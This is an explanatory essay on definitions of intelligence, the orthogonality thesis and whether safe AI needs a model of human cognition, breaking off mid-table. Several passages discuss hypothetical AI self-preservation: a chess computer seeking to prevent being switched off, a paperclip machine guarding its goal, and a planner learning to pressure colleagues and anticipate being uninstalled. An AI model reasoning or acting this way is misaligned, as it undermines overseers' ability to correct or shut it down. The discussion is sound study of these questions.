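# Definitions of intelligence, and whether designing a safe AI requires a model of human cognition

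## The designer's problem: capable systems and human values

AI alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want and value. Two underlying questions are what intelligence is and how much the builders of such systems have to know about human cognition, meaning how people think, choose and err. Many AI theorists define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, whatever the goals may be, while psychologists have mostly described it as a collection of human abilities, including social understanding. The answer to the first question affects the second, because if intelligence is only skill at achieving goals, a very intelligent system may have goals that nobody would want it to have, and information about what people want has to come from somewhere else.

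### Planning a week

Suppose Ruth asks a software assistant to plan her week. She has twelve meetings and errands to fit in, she mentions dinner at "the usual place", and she leaves the rest to the software. The assistant needs the skill to find free slots, move meetings without creating clashes, and operate the booking sites. It also needs to know what Ruth wants, most of which she hasn't said.

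The field has standard terms for the parts of this case. An *agent* is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, here the assistant. Its *environment* is everything it acts on and gets information from: the calendar, the booking sites, the diaries of Ruth's colleagues, and Ruth. A *goal* is a state of the world that the agent's actions steer towards, such as a week in which every errand has a slot. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in each situation, for example "if a new meeting clashes with the dentist, propose another time". A *reward function* gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, so it can rank two weeks that both reach the goal. A *human model* is any representation inside the system of how people think, choose, judge or approve, even one as small as a stored note that Ruth hates early calls.

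Suppose the designer writes a reward function that gives one point for each item done. One plan gets all twelve done and fills every evening. Another gets ten done and leaves Thursday evening free for Ruth's sister. The function scores the plans at 12 and 10. If the free Thursday is worth three points to Ruth, she would score them 12 and 13, so the assistant picks the wrong plan. A better planner would pick the wrong plan more reliably, because being better at searching calendars doesn't reveal what the free Thursday is worth to her.

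*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the two requirements separately. Seven AI agents received 130 deliberately incomplete requests on a simulated iPhone and a record of 3,051 past events in one invented user's life. For the request "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the record identifies the restaurant, but only the user knows the time and party size. The agent can ask for these details from a language model that plays the user. Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven, averaged 91.6% on carrying out the operations (whether a reservation exists) and 69.4% on fitting them to the user (whether it is for the right place and time). It got everything right in 47.7% of the tasks.

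Some of that drop comes from the way Ning and colleagues built the test. An average task has about two operations and three personal details, and a single miss fails the task. The experts who revised the tasks also chose hidden values that differ from the apps' defaults where possible, to make lucky guesses rare. Opus 5 was right on 76.3% of the details that the record reveals, but on only 51.3% of those that only the user could supply, and it asked for fewer than half of the latter. So part of the failure comes from misreading evidence about the user, and part comes from not recognizing that the evidence is missing. Adding a phase for clarifying questions raised the success rate but also led to more needless questions. *π-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants over longer projects, describes a similar pattern, in which agents answer the explicit request plausibly but leave implicit preferences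 unresolved until the user spells them out.

A system can also have a model of its user that is wrong. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes an assistant that suggested audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities, then recorded this in its memory as the user's preference, although the user had never made that choice. *Vision* (2026) points out that a user may have no fixed preference between two options, in which case an assistant might do better to stop inferring one and take the option that is easier to reverse.

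### Two ideas of intelligence

On the narrow definition, the planner's intelligence is its success at reaching its goals, in Ruth's calendar and in many other settings, whether or not those goals are good. In the best-known version, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they also expressed mathematically. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted it in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) among several definitions by AI researchers. He contrasted these with the psychologists' definitions, which he dismissed as "mere black boxes containing human parts", and asked for a definition "not parochial to humans". He asked readers to imagine the Wright brothers designing their aeroplane around a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon.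 According to Quanta Magazine, most of the alignment community uses a definition of this kind, as did the philosopher Nick Bostrom in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It appeals to people who worry about safety partly because they can ask how capable a system is without assuming that it is benign.

The broad definition of intelligence is based on human abilities. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) traces psychologists' accounts from Charles Spearman, who in 1904 proposed one general ability alongside specific ones, to later lists that include practical, creative, musical, interpersonal and emotional intelligence. Some of these accounts mention solving problems and achieving goals, so the broad definition overlaps with the narrow one, but it also includes other abilities. A planner that fills Ruth's Thursday but cannot work out why she is annoyed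 lacks intelligence by the broad definition, though it may be highly intelligent by the narrow one even while pursuing the wrong goal.

*Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a commentary on a debate between the two AI researchers, suggests that they meant different things by "intelligence". Russell seemed to mean the capacity to influence the future in the service of many different goals, and Mitchell something closer to friendliness. Much of such a disagreement is verbal, but part of it is about how machines develop, which a definition can't settle. Someone who thinks of intelligence as a bundle of human abilities may expect machines to gain social understanding as their other abilities improve, while someone who thinks of it as success at given goals has no particular reason to expect that. Even if machines do gain that understanding, a planner that can tell what Ruth wants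 still needs a reason to act on it.

### Three claims about human cognition

People who say that safe AI requires a model of human cognition may mean any of these:

- The designer must understand how people think.
- The system must contain a human model.
- The system must itself think like a person.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes the first kind of complaint, that alignment research lacks a concrete theory of human values and has implicitly adopted one from economics. A designer who does understand people might know that someone tired will accept whatever timetable is on the screen. He could use that knowledge to build a planner out of fixed rules that leaves half an hour between meetings, books nothing after seven, and holds every draft until the next morning for approval. The designer's understanding of psychology shaped these rules, but the program only moves blocks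 of time and has no representation of Ruth or anyone else.

A system can also contain a model of a human that its designer did not write. The desktop assistant in *Deep Personalization* (2026) collects detailed rules from one user's behaviour, and a language model condenses them into a short description of that user's intentions and preferences. One entry, headed "Automation First", describes the user as handing repetitive work to agents and wanting no help with trivial one-off actions. The designers still supplied some psychology, because they instructed the language model not to treat a recurring application or task as a preference. That instruction relies on a small theory of how habits differ from wishes. Somebody has to supply such a theory, if only to recognise an error like the one about the audiobooks.

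A system that models people also doesn't have to resemble a person. Ruth's planner could predict which weeks she would approve of and then search through a million timetables, which no human secretary does. In a 2019 report on what it called comprehensive AI services, the Future of Humanity Institute described advanced AI as a set of services "informed by strong models of human (dis)approval" and contrasted this with a single, opaque agent. Conversely, a planner could copy the way a good secretary works, placing the largest item first and stopping at the first tolerable timetable, without holding any information about Ruth. Its makers wouldn't need to understand that method either if they trained the planner on records of secretaries at work.

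Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that human-like reasoning matters for trust, because some people and institutions may refuse to let any other kind of AI act for them when the stakes are high. In their survey of 150 people in the United States, a significant majority preferred a system with human-like reasoning in 5 of 16 fields, including medical allocation, bail decisions and military targeting. Scheduling team meetings was among the fields where people were least likely to care, so users would probably accept Ruth's planner whether or not it reasoned as they do. The systems were hypothetical, and respondents were told that all were equally accurate. The survey is therefore evidence that people prefer familiar reasoning in some fields when it involves no loss of accuracy, but it did not test whether such systems do less harm.

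The planner examples show that a designer's knowledge, a system's model of humans and a human style of reasoning can each occur without the others. They do not show whether a safe system can do without any of them. An argument that a safe system needs one of the three does not establish that it needs the others.

### Where the dispute began

In April 2001, Yudkowsky announced the first draft of a very long paper in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, listing "human psychology and AI psychology" among its subjects. The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, followed in June. He used "Friendly" to mean behaviour that benefits people and does not harm them, and said the word did not imply a copy of the human instincts for friendship.

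Much of *Creating Friendly AI* warns against anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to minds that may lack them. People hit back after a blow because evolution gave them the reflex. An AI would have no such reflex unless someone put it there, and it would need to know a lot about human society before hitting back looked like a solution. Yudkowsky makes the same argument about selfishness. He thinks it comes from natural selection acting on individuals, so a designer would have to add it to an AI.

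A machine without human motives can still be dangerous. In a footnote, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that runs a city's traffic and treats congestion as bad in itself, rather than because it keeps people from getting where they want to go. Such a controller might start running over pedestrians to increase speeds, without malice but also without any notion that this is bad. He calls a related failure "golemic", after the artificial servant of legend that follows its orders to the letter. A golemic machine does not grasp what the asker intended and settles on some arbitrary reading of the request. The planner that fills Ruth's Thursday is a mild example.

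Yudkowsky's remedy was to give the AI whatever produces wishes in people, so that it would arrive at the same wishes by itself. He wanted to base this on the psychology that nearly all humans share and keep the programmers' personal opinions out of it. So he clearly thought that the designer needs to understand psychology and that the system must be able to work out what people mean. It is less clear whether he thought the system should think like a person. He rejected human instincts as a guide to AI, but he concluded that a properly designed Friendly AI would have "all the structure of a human philosopher". Both can be true only if the way people reason about right and wrong can be separated from the rest of their psychology, and he called the conclusion "very tentative".

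*The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis, objected that writings of this school were far removed from the practical realities of programming. That is a fair description of the 2001 text, which consists of design arguments about machines that nobody had built. Researchers can now count cases of the golemic failure it describes in personal assistants, at least in the minor task of booking restaurants.

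### The designer's decisions

The designer of Ruth's planner, or of something much more powerful, faces a series of choices, and the early ones constrain the later ones. The designer first has to define intelligence, and can write the narrow definition as a formula to see what it leaves out. If it leaves out too much, the designer has to choose which human abilities to count. The designer then has to decide whether to put a human model into the system, because some researchers argue that leaving it out is safer.

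A designer who does include a model of human cognition must decide which parts of psychology it should cover and how to tell what Ruth values from what she does by mistake. If she skips the gym for three weeks, she may dislike it, or she may have been tired. The designer must then choose a mathematical model of how people decide between options and estimate the damage if that model is wrong. The model's data come from people who misjudge things, sometimes in predictable ways. Current assistants run on language models trained on an enormous quantity of human writing, so the designer must also decide how far to rely on what those models have already learned about people.

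## Stating intelligence as a formula, and what the formula leaves out

The narrow definition of intelligence leaves open how wide the range of environments is, how the agent learns what the goal is, and how to combine results from environments as different as playing chess and managing a calendar. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, answered all three questions with one equation. Its derivation matters to a designer because one step moves the choice of goals outside the agent.

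### From a sentence to a sum

In Legg and Hutter's scheme, an agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent sends back an action. In their example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The guess is the action, the dollar is the reward, and the tossing and paying are part of the environment. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right in half the cycles. If the coins are biased, a better agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

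In the equation, the agent π (pi) is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. The environment μ (mu) is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward. Neither rule specifies what goes on inside the agent, so π could represent a chess program or a person at a keyboard.

A tester can tell a person what to aim for, but Legg and Hutter did not want to assume that every agent understands language, so they used reward instead. Animal trainers use food for the same reason. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, and the tester sets a new task by changing what earns the reward.

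Success is hard to define when rewards arrive over time. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36, but after cycle 640 the explorer is ahead. Discounting later rewards would determine which agent is better, but the answer would depend on the discount rate. At 5% per cycle, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead, and any fixed horizon is too short for some tasks. Legg and Hutter therefore dropped discounting and admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. They define an agent's success in an environment as V, the total reward it can expect to collect there.

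Legg and Hutter included every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally. They gave simple environments more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

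They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen computer, the *reference machine*. A trillion zeros have a low K, since a short loop prints them. A trillion random binary digits almost certainly have no program much shorter than themselves. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment of complexity K(μ) has the weight 2 to the power of minus K(μ). Multiplying each weight by the agent's success and adding everything up gives

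$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where E is the set of admitted environments and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The formula ranks simple agents in a plausible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation does better, and adding a longer memory or a little planning raises the score again. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores below the agent with the table because it can only play chess, which is one complicated environment among infinitely many. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, scores highest. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights them by simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

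Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an exact score for anything, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter say they have a definition, not a test, and suggest approximating the sum by trying an agent on a large sample of randomly generated programs. They are unsure how well people would do. Much of the human brain specializes in handling the human senses, so a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. They don't see this as a problem, though it would count against any definition that starts from tests of human ability.

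### Two agents in two environments

A toy version with only two environments shows how the weights work. The shortest program for environment X is 2 bits long and the shortest for Y is 5 bits, so X has a weight of 1/4 and Y a weight of 1/32. Real environments need far longer programs. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in X and 0 in Y. Agent B's is 0.5 in X and the maximum of 1 in Y.

| Complexity | Score of A | Score of B |
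|---|---|---|
| X 2 bits, Y 5 bits | 0.9/4 + 0/32 = 0.225 | 0.5/4 + 1/32 = 0.156 |
| X 5 bits, Y 2 bits | 0.9/32 + 0/4 = 0.028 | 0.5/32 + 1/4 = 0.266 |

In the top row, A is the more intelligent agent, even though B is competent in both environments and perfect in Y. B's result in Y adds only 0.031 to its score. A scores higher as long as X is at least two bits simpler than Y, but B scores higher if the difference is only one bit.

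The bottom row shows how choosing a different reference machine can change the result. A maze takes a shorter program on a computer with a built-in command for drawing mazes than on one without it. If the new machine swaps the complexities of X and Y, B leads by almost ten to one, even though neither agent has changed.

Switching reference machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to the Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of a program that lets the new machine run the old one's programs. For a string whose complexity is a million bits, a translator of 100 bits hardly matters. But the formula uses K as an exponent, so 100 extra bits divide an environment's weight by 2^100, or about 10^30. Legg and Hutter accept that the ranking of two agents can change with the machine. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines, and they mention limiting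 the machine's complexity, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant solution.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that for any policy a computer can follow, even a useless one such as never pressing a key, there is a reference machine on which that policy scores arbitrarily close to the highest possible score. Roughly, the shortest programs on such a machine describe environments that cut off all reward forever as soon as the agent departs from the policy. They also showed that an AIXI built for one reference machine can score close to the bottom when someone measures it with another.

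Machines of this sort are contrived, and Leike and Hutter did not show that two natural reference machines would disagree about whether a person is more intelligent than a chess program. But their result does undermine Legg and Hutter's claim that the measure depends on no subjective criteria, because someone has to choose the machine, and that choice determines which environments count most.

### Three rival definitions

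Legg and Hutter's score leaves out the computing power an agent uses, which Yudkowsky thought should matter. In 2008 he proposed measuring *optimization power*, or how small a target the agent hits among all the possible outcomes. It is the number of times one would have to halve the full set of outcomes to get down to the share that are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one it achieved. If Ruth's planner picks the single best of 1,024 timetables, it has 10 bits of optimization power. If three other timetables are just as good, it has 8. Yudkowsky, and later MIRI, then divided this number by the resources used, so a planner that finds the best timetable in two seconds is more intelligent than one that needs twenty.

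Legg and Hutter had already rejected this kind of amendment. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They call getting the most intelligence per unit of computation a key goal of AI research, but they keep efficiency out of the definition. Their formula already rewards one kind of efficiency, since an agent that learns slowly loses reward while it is learning.

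Pei Wang, who builds general reasoning systems, goes further than Yudkowsky. In 1995 he defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". In his view, scarcity makes intelligence necessary, because a system with complete knowledge and unlimited time could simply compute the right answer. AIXI, with its unlimited computation, gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure but falls outside Wang's definition. Legg and Hutter find this odd, because if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, they would still want to call the resulting machines intelligent.

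Wang's definition has a consequence for safety, which he discussed in a published 2012 exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute that became MIRI. Muehlhauser used a definition close to Yudkowsky's, in which an agent's goals stay fixed while it gets better at reaching them. Wang expected an adaptive system to derive new goals from its experience, which its designers could not fully foresee, so he thought its upbringing would matter at least as much as its initial design. If he is right, giving a system the correct goal at the start is not enough to make it safe, and its goals depend more on its intelligence than Yudkowsky's school supposes.

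In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a third measure: how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it has had. He argues that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill at chess or at calendars with enough training data. ARC Prize, a foundation he co-founded, has built a series of tests on this idea. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published in September 2026, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

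The newest test in the series, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 environments. The scoring divides the number of actions needed by the second-best of ten first-time human players by the number the AI needs, then squares the result. An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1% for that level, so trying everything leads to a low score. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score.

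When the test came out in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A *harness* is the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it retains between moves. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort is set to none, 34 points above its best Standard result.

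OpenAI had raised the issue before. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 7.8% officially and 38.3% on OpenAI's own setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, while Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning. Chollet replied that general settings open to every customer are fair, but a harness with built-in knowledge of the benchmark is not. Tests with Duke University provide good evidence for this distinction. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-tailored harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

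In the newest entries in ARC Prize's results table, dated October and November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 100% and three other models scored above 97%. These scores may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%, because the table does not show which harness was used and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* mixes results from both harnesses.

In Legg and Hutter's formula, the agent is whatever sends the actions, so a model with a better memory attached is a better agent, and the dispute over harnesses would not arise. Chollet has to ask where the ability came from, because a person who writes the strategy into the harness has done the learning for the model. Training raises the same question. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 named the hidden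 rules of a conventional puzzle before its first move, but did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. The creator of those puzzles thinks the pattern fits training on similar games, though he can't tell what Anthropic trained on. If he is right, part of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from practice, which Chollet's definition is meant to discount.

### Where the goals come from

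The designer of Ruth's planner could adopt any of these definitions and still not know what to make the planner do. In the formula, reward comes from the environment, which Legg and Hutter say implicitly defines the goal, and E contains environments with every computable rule for assigning reward.

Two environments could contain the same calendar, the same booking sites and the same Ruth, but reward the planner for different things. One rewards it for each item done, and the other for how glad Ruth is at the end of the week to have had it. Success in either adds to the planner's universal intelligence, and so does success in a third environment that rewards double-booking her. The environment that counts items probably has the largest weight of the three, because counting takes a shorter program than a full account of what Ruth cares about. If that account needs 1,000 more bits, the second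 environment's weight is smaller by a factor of 2 to the power of 1,000, so success there hardly affects the planner's score.

A planner with a high score wouldn't necessarily serve Ruth badly. If a very intelligent planner were reliably rewarded for the weeks she values, it would probably find out how to produce them. But the formula takes the reward signal as given, and no signal that reliably tracks those weeks exists ready-made. Ruth can press a button marked "good week", but she may press it because she is in a hurry or because the timetable looks tidy, and then the planner learns to produce tidy timetables.

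Yudkowsky's measure has the same gap, since it ranks outcomes by the agent's own preferences. A planner whose only preference is to clear the list scores the full 10 bits for the timetable that fills Thursday. ARC-AGI-3 comes slightly closer to Ruth's problem, because the player has to discover the goal. But that goal is a winning condition that a game designer fixed in advance, and the game confirms when the player has met it. What Ruth wants from next week isn't stored anywhere as a condition that can be checked this way.

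### Why defenders count this as a merit

People who worry about dangerous AI mostly want a definition of intelligence that doesn't depend on what a machine's goals are. If it required good goals, superintelligent machines would be safe by definition. A machine that outwitted everyone in pursuit of something terrible would then need another name, but it would be just as dangerous.

This attitude rests on the *orthogonality thesis*, Bostrom's 2012 claim that an agent could in principle have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. An agent pursues a *final* goal for its own sake and an *instrumental* goal as a means to something else. "More or less" leaves room for exceptions such as the goal of being stupid. The word "orthogonal" comes from geometry, where a point's position on one of two axes at right angles doesn't limit its position on the other.

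Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave the thesis its fullest defence in 2013. One of his arguments uses ideal agents like AIXI, whose definition works the same way whatever reward is put into it. Another is that if the thesis were false, there would be some goal that no highly intelligent agent could have. People could then build a brilliant agent with a slightly different goal, but never one with this goal, however long they tried and however much they knew. Armstrong finds that very hard to believe. He also points out that highly able people have had very different aims, some of them monstrous.

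These arguments make it likely that a highly intelligent agent with a given bad goal could exist. They don't show how often anyone would build one. The argument from AIXI also applies only to agents whose goal is a separate component, and many systems may not have such a component.

### One word with two meanings?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to the way people use the thesis. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument that AI could bring about human extinction:

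- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. When Bostrom explains superintelligence, he describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Müller and Cannon call this *general* intelligence. When he explains orthogonality, he says he means roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or skill at finding means to given ends. This is close to what Legg and Hutter measure. An argument is invalid if a key term changes meaning between its premises.

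Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" in the same sense throughout. They doubt orthogonality if both premises are about general intelligence. People reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them and then act on the new ones. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could realize there are better things to do. A machine that exceeds people in virtually every domain should be able to do the same.

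If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the danger seems to disappear. AlphaZero plays Go far better than any human and threatens nobody, because it considers nothing beyond the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has imagined a chess computer that realizes it would win more games if it had more computing power and nobody could switch it off. Müller and Cannon reply that this computer has left its original *frame*, the range of things it treats as relevant, and that general intelligence consists of moving between frames. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. If a machine can widen its frame that far, there is no obvious reason why it would stop before considering whether winning at chess matters.

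Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. Believers in the standard argument expect it to think things like "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and even that killing everyone would improve its chances. They don't expect it to think that some things are more important than winning. The line between these thoughts looks arbitrary to Müller and Cannon.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, and asks by what standard it would judge the alternatives. Suppose its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and it considers switching to preserving ecosystems. It has not switched yet, so it compares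 the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. Switching would lead to fewer, so it keeps its goal. Researchers call this tendency *goal integrity*.

The machine would change its goal in some cases. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the machine and every paperclip it came across, but offer to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the machine adopted a goal about ecosystems instead. Switching would then result in more paperclips, so the machine would rewrite its goal. Because this change still serves the old goal, Häggström sees no sign of an ability beyond the instrumental kind. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal.

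In discussing AlphaGo+++, he distinguishes between being able to consider a statement and concluding that it is true. A superintelligent machine can consider whether the moon consists of green cheese, and because it is intelligent, it will conclude that the moon doesn't. It can just as easily consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. The answer is no if "utility" means games of Go won. If it means pleasure minus suffering, the machine can agree that the utility is negative and carry on as before, since knowing this gives it no reason to care.

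The weakest part of the reply is its assumption that a fixed final goal is possible, which is the point in dispute. When the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the paperclip machine couldn't come to see that ecosystems are worth more, Häggström answered that in that case its goal had never been paperclips, but something like "paperclips until I find something worthier". He concedes that this is somewhat circular. The assumption would fail if there is an objective morality, every sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and every agent that discovers it acts on it. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and doubts it, but he won't rule it out. Armstrong suggested to him that the truth could lie in between, with a limited number of goals that reflective machines end up with. The task for alignment would then be to start a machine close enough to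 a good goal.

In an online discussion of their paper, Müller and Cannon said they had meant that superintelligent AI would *definitely* be out of control, but conceded that the argument may not need so strong a claim. They said they had no theory of how goals relate to each other, or of whether some goal has to stay fixed for an agent to judge anything. They also stressed that they were criticising one argument, not denying the risk. But they kept their reading of the orthogonality thesis, which implies that a machine cannot even consider whether a world with much pleasure is better than a world with much pain. Readers objected that the thesis is about which goals an agent can have and doesn't limit what it can think about. They are right about Bostrom's wording. One reader offered a computable relative of AIXI as an example of a superintelligence with a fixed goal. The reply was that such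 agents don't reason about their goals at all. That is a fair answer, so the example doesn't show what a machine that does reason about its goals would do.

Müller and Cannon are right that Bostrom explains intelligence in two ways, and that nobody can assume that what holds for the skill of finding means also holds for every ability a superintelligence would have. Their argument fails when it moves from widening the frame to revising the goal. Omohundro's chess computer looks for whatever else would help it win. Its search can cover power stations, human psychology and its own off switch without ever considering whether winning is worthwhile. Ruth's planner could likewise learn which of her colleagues give way under pressure and how likely she is to uninstall it, all to clear the list. So the line that they call arbitrary is the ordinary one between means and ends. Human reflection doesn't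 justify the move either, because it shows that an intelligent being *can* revise its goals, while their objection requires that intelligence always includes doing so.

Häggström's defence applies to fewer machines than he suggests. Goal integrity follows for a machine that already judges everything by a single fixed goal, but it is much less clear for a machine that has several competing goals or, as Wang expects, acquires goals as it learns. Such a machine might change its goals a lot, and neither paper shows that the changes would tend to be improvements.

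Even without the equivocation, the argument is incomplete. Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, but showing that there is a risk requires a probability. To get from "a superintelligent machine could have a goal that is fatal to us" to "we are in danger", one needs a premise about how real machines get their goals and how often that process goes wrong. Häggström fills the gap by estimating the probability of an AI-related catastrophe of this kind in the next hundred years at around 10%, a figure he defends in a separate book. The formula for universal intelligence can't provide this probability because it takes the reward as given, while in practice people have to decide what to reward.

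## Choosing which human abilities to count

A designer who finds Legg and Hutter's formula too sparse can instead use the broad definition of intelligence and list the abilities a good system should have. Psychologists have made such lists for over a century, mainly to explain why some people do better on tests than others. The lists differ in how many abilities they include and whether understanding other people is one of them, which matters to someone building Ruth's planner.

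### How psychologists sort abilities

Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Someone with a large vocabulary, for instance, tends to be above average at mentally rotating shapes. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold*, and Spearman explained it with a single general factor, *g*. Researchers estimate g by finding the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between people as possible, typically 40–60% according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Estimates of g from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and g strongly predicts school results, job performance and health.

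None of this proves that one mental capacity causes the correlations. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that every test draws on many small mental processes. Any two tests would share some of these processes, so their scores would correlate even if there were no general ability. According to a later theory, abilities help each other grow, as when a child who reads well learns more from a mathematics book. Krakauer therefore distinguishes g as a statistical summary, which is well established, from g as a cause, which is still disputed.

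The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC, keeps g and adds two levels below it. Part of it comes from Raymond Cattell's distinction between *fluid* ability, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and *crystallized* ability, such as vocabulary, which depends on what they have learned. Pothos and Widdows note that fluid ability declines with age while crystallized ability grows. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes a version of CHC with g at the top, nine broad abilities in the middle and about 70 narrow ones at the bottom.

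Other psychologists think this gives too much weight to the kind of thinking schools test. In 1985 Robert Sternberg proposed three abilities: analytical (solving problems), creative (coping with new situations) and practical (dealing with one's surroundings). Howard Gardner had gone further in 1983 with his theory of multiple intelligences, which grew to include eight: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, naturalistic, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). Gardner relied on evidence such as brain injuries that destroy one ability and spare the rest, and prodigies with a single outstanding gift, rather than starting from correlations between tests.

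If Gardner's intelligences are largely independent, people's scores on them should not correlate much. Visser, Ashton and Vernon (2006), in *Beyond g*, checked this by giving 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences. The linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests all correlated substantially with one general factor, g, while the musical, bodily and intrapersonal tests correlated with it more weakly. Gardner replied that most of the tests relied on language and logic whatever their subject, and that a fair test would look at how people use an ability in practice. He also said that he did not deny that g exists, but doubted its importance outside schoolwork and similar tasks.

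His first reply has some merit, since answering a written question about a quarrel is different from calming one. But hardly anyone has built the tests his theory needs, and until they exist, the correlations count against it. The result for the interpersonal tests may explain why some people expect machines to become socially perceptive as they get better at everything else, since the two tend to go together in people.

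The schemes put social and emotional ability in different places:

| Scheme | Main division | Social and emotional ability |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's g | One general factor, plus skills specific to each test | No separate place |
| CHC | g, broad abilities, narrow abilities | Emotional intelligence is a tentative broad ability in a 2018 revision |
| Sternberg | Analytical, creative, practical | Mostly part of practical intelligence |
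| Gardner | Eight intelligences | Two of the eight |

### An AGI score from ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. They use CHC to set this target because they consider it the best-tested model of human cognition, and because nearly all the major clinical intelligence tests now follow it. The 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, who helped develop CHC, and Omohundro, who imagined the chess computer that resists being switched off.

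Their score has ten domains worth 10 points each, and 100 points means AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
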